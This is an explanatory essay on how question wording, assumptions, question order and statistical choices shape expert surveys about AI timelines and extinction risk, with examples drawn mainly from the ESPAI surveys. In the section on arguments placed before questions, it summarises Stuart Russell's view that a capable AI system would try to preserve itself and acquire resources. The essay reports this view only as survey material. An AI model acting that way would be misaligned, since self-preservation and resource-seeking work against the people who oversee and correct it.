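The same scale would be useless for a question about extinction, because it would put one chance in five and one in a billion in the same category, "quite unlikely". Questions about low risks need much narrower categories at the bottom of the scale, such as "less than 1 in 10,000" and "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". But respondents may take a long list of tiny numbers as a hint that the right answer is tiny, so survey writers should test different lists on different groups.

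Some ESPAI scales have no numbers. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and 44% chose "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Since most researchers' dates are spread over several decades, one person might call a ten-year difference moderate and another might call it trivial. Concrete examples can help. In the ESPAI question about how much thought people have given to smarter-than-human machines, the option "a little" includes the example that the subject has come up in conversation a few times.

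### Agreeing with a statement

In mid-2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that works with human language (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of the respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

This figure is a share of respondents and can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Respondents were asked only whether a catastrophe is plausible, so each had to decide how likely it must be to count as plausible. A researcher who puts the chance at 2% might agree because she thinks that is far too high a risk of something as bad as nuclear war. Her colleague might put it at 10% and disagree, because he uses "plausible" only for things he considers fairly likely.

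ESPAI's 2022 round took place at about the same time, and 48% of its respondents gave a probability of at least 10% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. Strangely, a larger share gave such an outcome a one-in-ten chance than called a catastrophe plausible, but the surveys differed in more than the answer format. ESPAI set no time limit for the outcome, told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, and recruited from different conferences. The comparison mainly shows that agreement with "plausible" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

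The table shows how three of these formats would record the same beliefs. The last column is a guess about typical readers.

| Belief about a catastrophe | Typed as a whole percentage | ESPAI's verbal scale | "A catastrophe is plausible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0% or 1% | Quite unlikely | Probably disagree |
| 1 in 200 | 0% or 1% | Quite unlikely | Could go either way |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | Quite unlikely | Could go either way |
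| 1 in 5 | 20% | Quite unlikely | Probably agree |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | About even chance | Agree |

Another weakness of such statements is *acquiescence*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a statement claims. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement. Since the two claims contradict each other, the shares should have added up to no more than 100%, but they added up to about 117%.

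Some people agree with a statement to be polite, or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. AI researchers may do this less than the general public, but they answer long surveys in a hurry. Acquiescence would have raised the 36% in the language researchers' survey, because agreeing there meant seeing a danger. If the statement were instead that developers can build superintelligence safely, acquiescence would make researchers look more confident in its safety than they are.

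A survey team can measure respondents' habit of agreeing with statements by asking half the sample whether they agree that developers can build superintelligence safely, and the other half whether they agree that developers can't. If 55% agree with the first statement and 60% with the second, at least 15 percentage points come from the wording or from chance. A better solution is to ask directly how likely a catastrophe is, so that respondents have no statement to agree with.

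### A vote share reported as a probability

Even a numerical answer can mislead readers who mistake what it measures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a useful assistant that doesn't transform society, while in the rapid one it outcompetes every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

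The experts on the panel estimated what percentage of its members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The average estimate was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, which the panel hadn't given.

A forecast of a vote share is different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario should answer 23% whether she is certain of that figure or it is only her best guess, so her answer doesn't show how sure she is.

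A respondent's probability of rapid progress could be much lower than the share of the panel she expects to choose that scenario. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be clearly rapid, in which case she expects 90% of the panel to choose it. Otherwise, she expects 15% to choose it, because experts rarely all agree. On average, she should expect 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5% of the panel to choose it. The expected share would equal her probability only if she thought the panel would be unanimous and right.

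The first report also left out the words "closest match". If AI outcompeted every software engineer but research still took years, the rapid scenario might be the closest match of the three even though half of its description was false. The chance that everything in the scenario comes true must therefore be lower than the chance that it is the closest match.

The institute asked experts to forecast the panel's votes because anyone can count those votes and score the forecasts, whereas no official statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress was "rapid". After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. To learn how likely the experts think that scenario is, the institute would also have to ask them for that probability.

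## Assumptions, examples and question order, and how to test them

A survey question may begin with an assumption, define a term by listing examples, or follow a summary of somebody's argument or questions on a related subject. An added assumption changes the question's meaning, but examples and earlier questions usually don't, so any difference they cause in the answers is a wording effect.

### What respondents have to assume

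ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, but its general extinction question doesn't. The instruction should make answers to the first question higher, but probably not by much, because few researchers seem to strongly doubt that HLMI will ever exist.

The assumption also limits which disasters count. In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, respondents judge the impact of HLMI itself. If terrorists used a weaker AI system to design a virus that killed everyone before HLMI existed, the general question would cover the disaster, because AI advances caused it, but the HLMI question would exclude it. This could help explain why the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 was 9% on the HLMI question, compared with 16.2% on the general question. It can't easily explain the whole gap, because researchers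 would have to expect over two-fifths of the danger to come before HLMI.

Neither question specifies what governments will do, so respondents have to include their own forecast of regulation. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will regulate AI strictly. She puts the risk of extinction at 5% if they do and 30% if they don't, so she answers 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. A minister who concludes from her answer that AI is safe enough without strict rules has misunderstood it, because the researcher puts the risk without them at 30%. A colleague who thinks the risk is 10% with or without strict regulation would give the same answer, so readers of the survey can't tell the two views apart.

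The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* dealt with this problem by describing scenarios. In one, nobody changes course. In another, called "Pragmatic Mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The difference between an expert's answers to the two scenarios shows how much she thinks such efforts would help. However, experts may disagree about which efforts are cost-effective.

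### What "unimpeded" changes

The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added a sentence in brackets to ESPAI's general extinction question: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." The researcher in the example above would answer about 30% to this version and 10% to the original, without contradicting herself. The added sentence rules out most government action, but not caution by the companies. It also leaves some doubt about whether existing laws count as "external intervention".

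The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. If the added sentence explains this gap by itself, a researcher who answers 16.2% to the original question would answer 50.5% to the Harvard version. Even if she thinks outside intervention would remove the risk completely, she can put the chance of unimpeded development at no more than 16.2 / 50.5, or 32%, so she must be at least 68% sure that outsiders will intervene. If she thinks a 5% risk would remain after intervention, she must be about 75% sure. Some researchers may think this way, but it takes a lot of confidence in governments.

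There are simpler explanations. People chose to attend the event, which was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were probably much more worried about AI than most people to begin with. The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, 93% agreed beforehand. When asked the same question, 70% of US voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Wording can't explain these gaps, though some of the difference may reflect a change of opinion since then.

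The answer format may have mattered too. The audience chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", each with a description such as "unlikely". People who are unsure often choose an option near the middle of a list, and the middle range here was 40–60%. Every answer in the lowest range also counted as 2.5%, even if the person thought the risk was one in a million.

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who ran the survey, mention most of these differences. Because all the differences occurred together, nobody can tell how much the added sentence contributed. To find out, a survey team would have to show the sentence to a random half of one group.

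### Examples in a definition

ESPAI did run such an experiment on a list of examples. One question asks how much society should prioritise "AI safety research", compared with how much it does now. The original definition gives four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, proving mathematically that AI systems meet their specifications, and policy research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that the new version added a fifth, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. Researchers who care about discrimination might have given safety research a higher priority after reading the new version.

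Grace and colleagues detected no difference between the versions among 1,329 respondents (p = 0.56). If the new example had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 56% of the time. A small survey could produce the same p-value even if the example mattered, but this one was large enough to rule out a big effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference was very probably less than a seventh of one step on the five-point scale. The team therefore combined the versions and reported that 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority.

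Examples could still influence answers despite this result. The new example was only one of five, and the definition above the list already stated what the term covered. In the experiment with college graduates, the examples came with probabilities and gave people a scale they didn't have before. ESPAI also didn't test a definition without "long-term existential risks", a phrase that seems more likely to influence answers than the mention of bias research.

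Some other examples in ESPAI show respondents how to fill in a box. The 2022 questionnaire has five questions about how much less AI progress there would have been with less of an input such as funding, and all five mention 20 as a possible answer. Someone with no firm view may type a number close to 20. The team could easily test this by changing the example to 60 for half the respondents.

Examples can also leave gaps in an answer scale. Experts in the Delphi study divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. "Severe" financial losses ran from $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones started at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $30 billion had to choose a level that didn't fit.

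### An argument before the question

ESPAI includes questions about the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. These questions begin with a long quotation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a system's goals may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources to achieve its goals. He compares the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

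Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem. According to AI Impacts, 13% of the 1,322 who answered in 2023 called it one of the most important problems in the field, 41% very important and 32% moderately important. The other 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem.

Everyone who answered had just read an argument for worrying by Russell, a well-known expert, with no reply from a critic. Three of the five possible answers also began with "yes", and 86% of respondents chose one of those. That is a reasonable measure of how researchers react to Russell's argument. But the survey has no version without the argument, so it can't show how many would have called the problem important without reading it.

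The next question is how valuable it is to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. It offers equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable answers, and 31% of respondents said more valuable, 30% less valuable and 39% about the same. The two results are consistent, since a researcher can think a problem is important but too early to work on. But a reporter who quoted only the 86% would make the field sound far more committed to alignment research than one who quoted only the 31%.

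The Harvard event gives a rough idea of how much an argument can change people's answers. The audience answered the same questions before and after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, in which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause extinction. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved to a higher range, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The event had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they thought the speaker wanted them to. If researchers react in the same way, Russell's argument would mostly influence those who hadn't heard it before.

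The survey team could measure the argument's effect by giving one group the argument, a second group the argument with a short rebuttal, and a third only a neutral sentence defining the alignment problem. The third group needs the definition because a question about "this argument" makes no sense on its own.

### Earlier questions

In a 1980 experiment on question order, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. About 55% said yes when this question came first, and about 75% said yes when it came right after a question about whether communist countries should let American reporters in. Most people wanted that freedom for American reporters and then found it hard to refuse it to communist reporters.

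Earlier questions can also push answers in the opposite direction. Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, but about 48% did when it followed a question about abortion where the baby was likely to have a serious defect. Not wanting more children may have seemed a weaker reason by comparison.

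Both effects could occur in ESPAI. Someone who types 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes on the third page may repeat that number for the extinction question at the end to be consistent. In its FAQ, AI Impacts cites the similar medians for these questions as evidence that the result is robust, but the similarity is weaker evidence if people were repeating themselves. The survey can't test this because nobody gets the extinction question first. It also can't show how the questions about four occupations affect the FAOL date, because they always come before it.

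But the random paths through the survey allow some tests. According to the FAQ, half the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Comparing their answers about "extremely bad" outcomes with everyone else's would show whether asking about everyday risks first changed the answers. With about 1,350 people in each half, this comparison would probably detect a gap of five percentage points or more in the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

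The comparison would also help explain why the mean for "extremely bad" fell between 2022 and 2023, since the questions about everyday risks were new in 2023. Thinking about misinformation first might have led people to put more probability on outcomes that are merely "bad". If so, the half who saw those questions should have given lower answers for "extremely bad" than the other half. If the halves gave similar answers, the new questions didn't cause the fall.

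A similar comparison is possible for Russell's argument. About half the respondents seem to have read it, while the others got the question about safety research. Both groups then got the extinction question. A difference between the two groups' answers would suggest that the argument affected their estimates, but it would probably understate the effect because the definition of safety research also mentions existential risks. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can attempt these comparisons.

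### Testing a question before the survey

The cheapest test is a *think-aloud interview*, in which someone answers the question while explaining what she thinks it means. AI Impacts refined the new questions in its 2023 survey through several rounds of interviews with computer science students and others. For a question about extinction, the interviewer should find out which disasters the person has in mind, whether she is counting on governments to act, and whether she thinks the question requires her to assume anything. If one person in eight misreads a question, ten interviews have a 74% chance of including at least one person who does, and twenty have a 93% chance. But that is too few people to measure how much the misreading changes the survey's results.

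The survey itself can collect similar information. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that roughly a tenth of respondents were asked how they had interpreted the question on HLMI dates, and another tenth which considerations had mattered to them. This takes little of anyone's time. If many people who answer the extinction question write that they expect strict regulation, the team knows that its figures depend on that expectation.

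The next step is a *pilot*, a small trial run with real respondents. It can reveal questions that many people skip, answers that make no sense and numbers entered in the wrong unit. ESPAI's 2023 pilot tested payment instead. The team offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003, and decided to pay everyone because the group offered money responded much more often. A pilot of that size is too small to compare wordings reliably, because 1,003 invitations would produce about 150 answers at the survey's overall response rate of 15%.

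The main test is a split-ballot experiment that changes one element at a time. Grace describes in the FAQ how she varied the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations to see which got more responses. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, and she could draw no precise conclusions because she also varied other parts of the invitation and sent only small batches. The 2023 survey tested its new wordings better. When the team wanted to change two existing questions, it gave some respondents the old version and others the new one, so it could measure the effect of the change and still compare answers to the old version with those from earlier years.

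A team can test two elements at once by using every combination of them. For the extinction question, one group could see the original, a second the assumption that HLMI will exist, a third the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded, and a fourth both. The team can then compare the two groups that see "unimpeded" with the two that don't. This comparison uses everyone's answers, so testing both elements doesn't require twice as many people as testing one.

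Assumptions can also be used to check whether answers are consistent. Suppose one group is asked to assume unimpeded development, another is asked to assume strict regulation, and a third is given no assumption. If researchers think regulation reduces the risk, the third group's mean estimate should lie between the other two, apart from chance variation, because its members have to weigh both possibilities. A mean clearly outside that range would be a wording effect.

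Finally, the team should write down its analysis plan before it sees the answers. It could compare the versions by mean, median or the share of people who gave at least 10%, and it could include everyone or only experienced researchers. If the wording has no effect and the team makes five independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 23% chance of getting at least one. The plan should specify the main comparison and how the team will treat unusable answers. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan for the 2023 survey in advance.

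### How many people a test needs

Most survey teams accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% *power*). For two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed for each version is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

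In 2023, the share of respondents who gave a disaster at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. To tell these two shares apart, a team needs 7.85 × (0.378 × 0.622 + 0.514 × 0.486) / 0.136², or about 210 people per version. Smaller differences require far more people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The last column below assumes two versions and ESPAI's response rate of 15%.

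| Shares to tell apart | People per version | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37.8% and 51.4% | 210 | 2,800 |
| 38% and 48% | 380 | 5,100 |
| 38% and 43% | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| 38% and 41% | 4,200 | 56,000 |

The 2023 team found email addresses for about 20,000 researchers. A test that used all of them could barely detect a five-point effect. To detect a three-point effect, the team would have to invite almost three times as many people, or persuade over 40% of those on its list to respond.

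The Harvard audience was far too small to test for a subtle wording effect. If half of the 129 people who answered before the event had seen the question without "unimpeded", the survey could have reliably detected only a gap of about 24 percentage points or more in the share who put the risk at 40% or higher.

A team could use fewer respondents by asking everyone both versions, because it can then compare each person's two answers. But people remember their first answer and may adjust the second to match it, or give a different second answer because they think the team expects one. The team should therefore randomise which version comes first and check whether the first answers alone show the same effect.

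## Combining and reporting answers to different wordings

After a survey closes, the team has to combine thousands of answers into a few summary figures. For a question about dates, each ESPAI respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. Respondents don't control either step, and the team's choices in them can move a date by decades or even centuries.

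### Fitting a curve to three answers

The team needs whole curves because one date format produces probabilities and the other produces years. With a curve for each person, it can average everyone's probability for the same year. Curves also make survey rounds comparable even though, as Adamczewski notes, the years in the fixed-years question move with the survey date, so "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 round and 2043 in the next one.

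Two numbers determine a gamma curve. The scale stretches it along the time axis, and the shape fixes the ratios between the times at which it reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The team can choose these numbers so that the curve passes through two of a person's points, but it will then pass through the third only by chance.

A hypothetical researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. She thinks it will come either fairly soon or after a very long time. The table compares two gamma curves, one through her first two points and one through her first and last.

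| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | – | – |
| Curve through the first two | 10% | 50% | 99.9996% | 0.010 | 0.93 |
| Curve through the first and last | 10% | 25% | 90% | 0.064 | 0.15 |

Grace's team picks the curve with the smallest *squared error*, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. The first of these two curves has the smaller error. The researcher left a 10% chance that the milestone would take more than a century, but the first curve puts that chance at about 1 in 270,000. In squared error, this counts as a miss of 10 percentage points, the same as turning 50% into 60%.

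Adamczewski prefers *log loss*, which heavily penalises a curve for being nearly certain when the respondent wasn't. If she states a probability p and the curve gives q, the loss at that point is

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q equals p. The last column of the table shows how far each curve exceeds that minimum over the three points. The second curve is much better on this measure.

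The same problem occurs with real answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance above 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for over 15% of the data. He also tried flexible curves, which pass through all three points exactly. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can check his results.

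Neither change affects the pooled forecast much, probably because most of the original curves fit acceptably. But any type of curve is a guess beyond the last year that respondents considered. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the last year the fixed-years group considered was 50 years away, and its mean probability of FAOL by then was 25%, so three-quarters of the group's probability lies beyond that year.

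### Averaging the curves

The next choice is how to combine the curves. The table returns to the five invented people whose curves the first section averaged.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their answers | 60%, 40%, 20%, 5%, 0% | 90%, 75%, 50%, 20%, 5% | 99%, 95%, 85%, 50%, 11% |
| Mean | 25% | 48% | 68% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 85% |

The two most optimistic people pull the mean above the median at 10 years, and the two most doubtful pull it far below the median at 40 years. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted, with the median curve starting below the mean curve and later overtaking it. The median curve is also steeper, so it makes the group look more certain than the mean curve does.

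The mean and median differ most at high probabilities. If the most doubtful of the five researchers thinks the milestone is impossible, the mean can't exceed 80% even when the other four are certain. The median reaches 80% after about 37 years regardless of what that person thinks. The mean can therefore take centuries to reach 80% when some researchers consider a milestone nearly impossible.

The median also has a weakness, because a few people can move it a lot when opinion is split. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of FAOL forecasts near zero and another near certainty. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 2% and the other 49 say 98%. If two people switch from 2% to 98%, the median jumps from 2% to 98%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%.

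A third method averages odds instead of probabilities, by multiplying them and taking a root (the *geometric mean of odds*). If one person says 1% and another says 10%, their mean probability is 5.5%. If the first changes her answer to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, although she now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Some forecasting researchers recommend it for this reason, but it doesn't work here because many respondents' curves are at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single 0% would make the pooled figure zero regardless of the other answers.

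Adamczewski avoided this problem by capping extreme answers. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same results as the geometric version would if probabilities below 10% were counted as 10% and those above 90% as 90%. He finds that hard to defend, because half the respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 answers and then applied his own. His method uses flexible curves and the median, and it combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

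| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, every task (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original, every occupation (FAOL) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combined median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and her team published 2116 as the 50% date for occupations. A rerun with analysis software rewritten from scratch gave 2110, so new code alone can apparently move that date by several years. AI Impacts planned to use the new code for later rounds. Anyone who compares 2116 with the 2098 date from the 2024 round should therefore check whether the same software produced both.

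The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original forecast. An average of two curves always lies between them, so merging the questions can't explain the earlier date. The switch from mean to median must explain most of it, since using flexible curves made little difference.

He also rated how much each choice matters and how sure he is that it is an improvement.

| Choice | Effect | His confidence |
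|---|---|---|
| Show the range of answers | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Merge tasks and occupations | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
| Use the median | High, on the dates | Very low |
| Use flexible curves | Minimal, on the dates | High |

He has very little confidence in the median, though it greatly affects the dates. He considers the mean reasonable too, and chose the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one pools years or probabilities. Quoting 2073 as a correction of 2047 would be a mistake.

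He is most confident about showing the range of answers, which doesn't change any date. The combined forecast for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

The original charts showed a few dozen individual curves and a shaded band around the average. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average, not how much researchers agree. It narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, and Grace and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that forecasts were converging. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

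### Whether to merge two wordings

Averaging makes sense when the versions are about the same number. The two date formats are, so each gives an imperfect measurement of one opinion, and an equal mixture is a fair compromise as long as nobody knows which is better. If the versions are about different things, their average is not an answer to either question. For example, the average of the year a student will graduate and the year she will retire is not an estimate of either date.

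It is unclear which of these cases applies to the task and occupation questions. Adamczewski treats them as two wordings of one question, which fits the literal definitions. But if some respondents thought the occupation question was about when employers will adopt the machines, 2073 mixes a date for inventing machines with a date for using them. A government would want the date of use to plan retraining schemes and the date of invention to plan safety rules for AI developers.

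He responds to such doubts by arguing that the original team already merges the two date formats, so anyone who rejects merging on principle would have to separate those too. This is a fair point about consistency, but the team could address it by publishing four forecasts, one for each combination of milestone and format.

Merging answers to the two questions also requires choosing weights. More than twice as many people answered about tasks as about occupations, so a simple mixture would mostly reflect the answers about tasks. Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give the two questions equal weight, so the result doesn't depend on how many people the software sent to each question. Equal weighting is also a judgment, and someone who thinks that many respondents misread the occupation question should give it less weight.

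The extinction questions clearly describe different events, since one version covers any cause and another covers only loss of control. Portfolio gives a combined mean of 18.2% for 2024, which happens to be almost the same as the 18.3% for the general version. Combining the answers did little harm here, but 18.2% is not the mean estimate for any single event.

### Which result people quote

Adamczewski has a practical reason for merging. He expects people to remember one number from the survey, and if the team publishes two, readers can pick the one that suits them. To see which number they pick, he looked at 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the preprint. Seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the task date, and one gave both the task and occupation dates.

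This small sample of academic articles doesn't show what newspapers do or prove that authors chose the date to support an argument. The task date comes first in the preprint's abstract and is based on more answers, so a hurried author would probably quote it anyway. Still, three of the six articles that gave only the task date have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an earlier date makes such a risk seem more urgent. Readers of those six articles wouldn't learn that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later.

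Press reports can be better than this. Portfolio gives both dates for 2024 and notes that the extinction question also covers a lasting loss of human power.

Other reports mislabel the statistics. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) gives 5% as the researchers' mean estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment, but 5% was the median and the mean was 16.2%. The article also quotes the finding that at least 41% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, which should have cast doubt on the 5% mean. Those respondents alone would add at least four points to the mean, so nearly everyone else would have had to answer close to zero.

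*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the opposite mistake by calling the 2047 date a median estimate, when it comes from the mean of all the curves. "50%" and "median" are easy to confuse because both describe a midpoint, one of a probability scale and the other of a group of people.

### What such answers are worth

Grace's team acknowledges that large wording effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the pooled forecasts, but adds that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings. Averaging works when people's errors go in different directions and cancel out. A wording effect shifts a whole group's answers in the same direction, so surveying more people only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted answer.

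Some critics would reject the numbers even if wording had no effect on them. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability needs a basis. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory to calculate it from, so forecasters have only personal judgment, which nobody can check against a record of similar forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of such numbers, and should prefer policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates.

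The philosopher Émile Torres made a related complaint about the 2023 survey. According to Breezy Scroll, Torres said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and a 2012 study found experts' long-range AI predictions no more accurate than those of non-experts. If that is right, researchers' forecasts deserve no more weight than other people's, but we still wouldn't know whether they are too high or too low.

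Some AI forecasts can be checked soon. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. All three groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours. But even if these forecasts prove accurate, that would be little evidence that the groups' longer-term forecasts are accurate too. Their median dates for eight-hour tasks were 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively, a difference of up to nine years.

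Grace's defence in the AI Impacts FAQ is that the median chance of extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in every round and every version of the question. The published medians support her. But all these versions ask for percentages, and college graduates gave far lower answers in the experiment where they switched to odds after seeing rare events. Her claim therefore holds for the wordings ESPAI has tried, which are fairly alike.

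In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median would fall below 5% if a new wording led about one in seven of those people to give an answer below 5%. Wording effects of that size are common in surveys. A median of 10% would be even easier to change, since only 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024.

Whether the differences between wordings matter depends on the decision. Suppose a government would pay for a safety measure only if the chance of disaster were above 7%. Going by the 2023 medians, it would pay if it used the version about loss of control (10%) but not if it used the general version (5%), although the general version covers more kinds of disaster. Going by the means, it would pay whichever version it used, because the lowest mean was 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers can't settle a decision like that. If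 the measure were cheap enough to be worth buying at a 1% risk, all the versions would lead to the same decision, and the government would only have to worry that asking for percentages might inflate the answers.

Grace also argues that the survey refutes the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, even if all its forecasts are bad. That claim, if true, would be a good reason for the public to relax. But over a third of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, and a wording effect would have to be enormous to make the whole group confident of safety.

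Grace adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding to leave a technology alone also depends on a guess about its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that some policies make sense under almost any guess. The two sides are closer than they seem, since Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and would often rather see people study the problem urgently than act on the exact figures. They still disagree about whether a widespread but unverifiable worry among experts is itself a reason for governments to act.

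### Change under constant wording

A question that distorts answers can still show change if the distortion stays the same, just as a bathroom scale that always adds three kilos can still show weight loss. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, compared with 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. No weighting of the two formats in 2023 could have produced a forecast of 37 years, so the team's choice of weights can't explain the shift.

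The size of a shift in years is less reliable, because wording can multiply a forecast instead of adding a fixed number of years to it. If one format doubles every waiting time, a real fall from 20 years to 12 looks like a fall from 40 to 24. The shift is then 16 years instead of 8, though it is 40% in both cases.

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected waits for HLMI and FAOL shrank by nearly the same proportion. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, or 35%. The two shifts look very different when measured in years, and Grace and colleagues write that expectations moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the phrasing. Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI became shorter and the wait for FAOL longer, but fewer than 100 people answered about FAOL in 2016, so chance may have played a part.

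A reporter could also truthfully say that forecasts had moved earlier or later, depending on which point of the curve they cited. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, but the 10% date moved from 2025 to 2027. The wait for a 10% chance still became shorter, falling from nine years to four.

Answers to more specific questions changed much less. For the 32 narrow tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Answers about what would follow HLMI hardly changed. The median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem to have changed their general outlook more than their expectations for particular tasks. One possible reason is that researchers' current mood, which ChatGPT had just changed, affects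 their answers more when the question is a broad one about all human work.

A question's meaning can change between survey rounds even if its wording stays the same. ESPAI asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If spending doubled between two rounds, a researcher who had always wanted the doubled amount would move from "more" to "about the same" without changing her mind. The share who wanted more rose slightly between 2022 and 2023. If society was also doing more safety research by then, the amount researchers wanted must have risen by more than the answers suggest.

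### How to report the result

When a survey asks a question in several wordings, the report should give the exact wording of each version, including any assumption respondents had to make, along with its result and the number of people who answered it. The report should also identify each figure as a mean or a median and show how widely individual answers varied.

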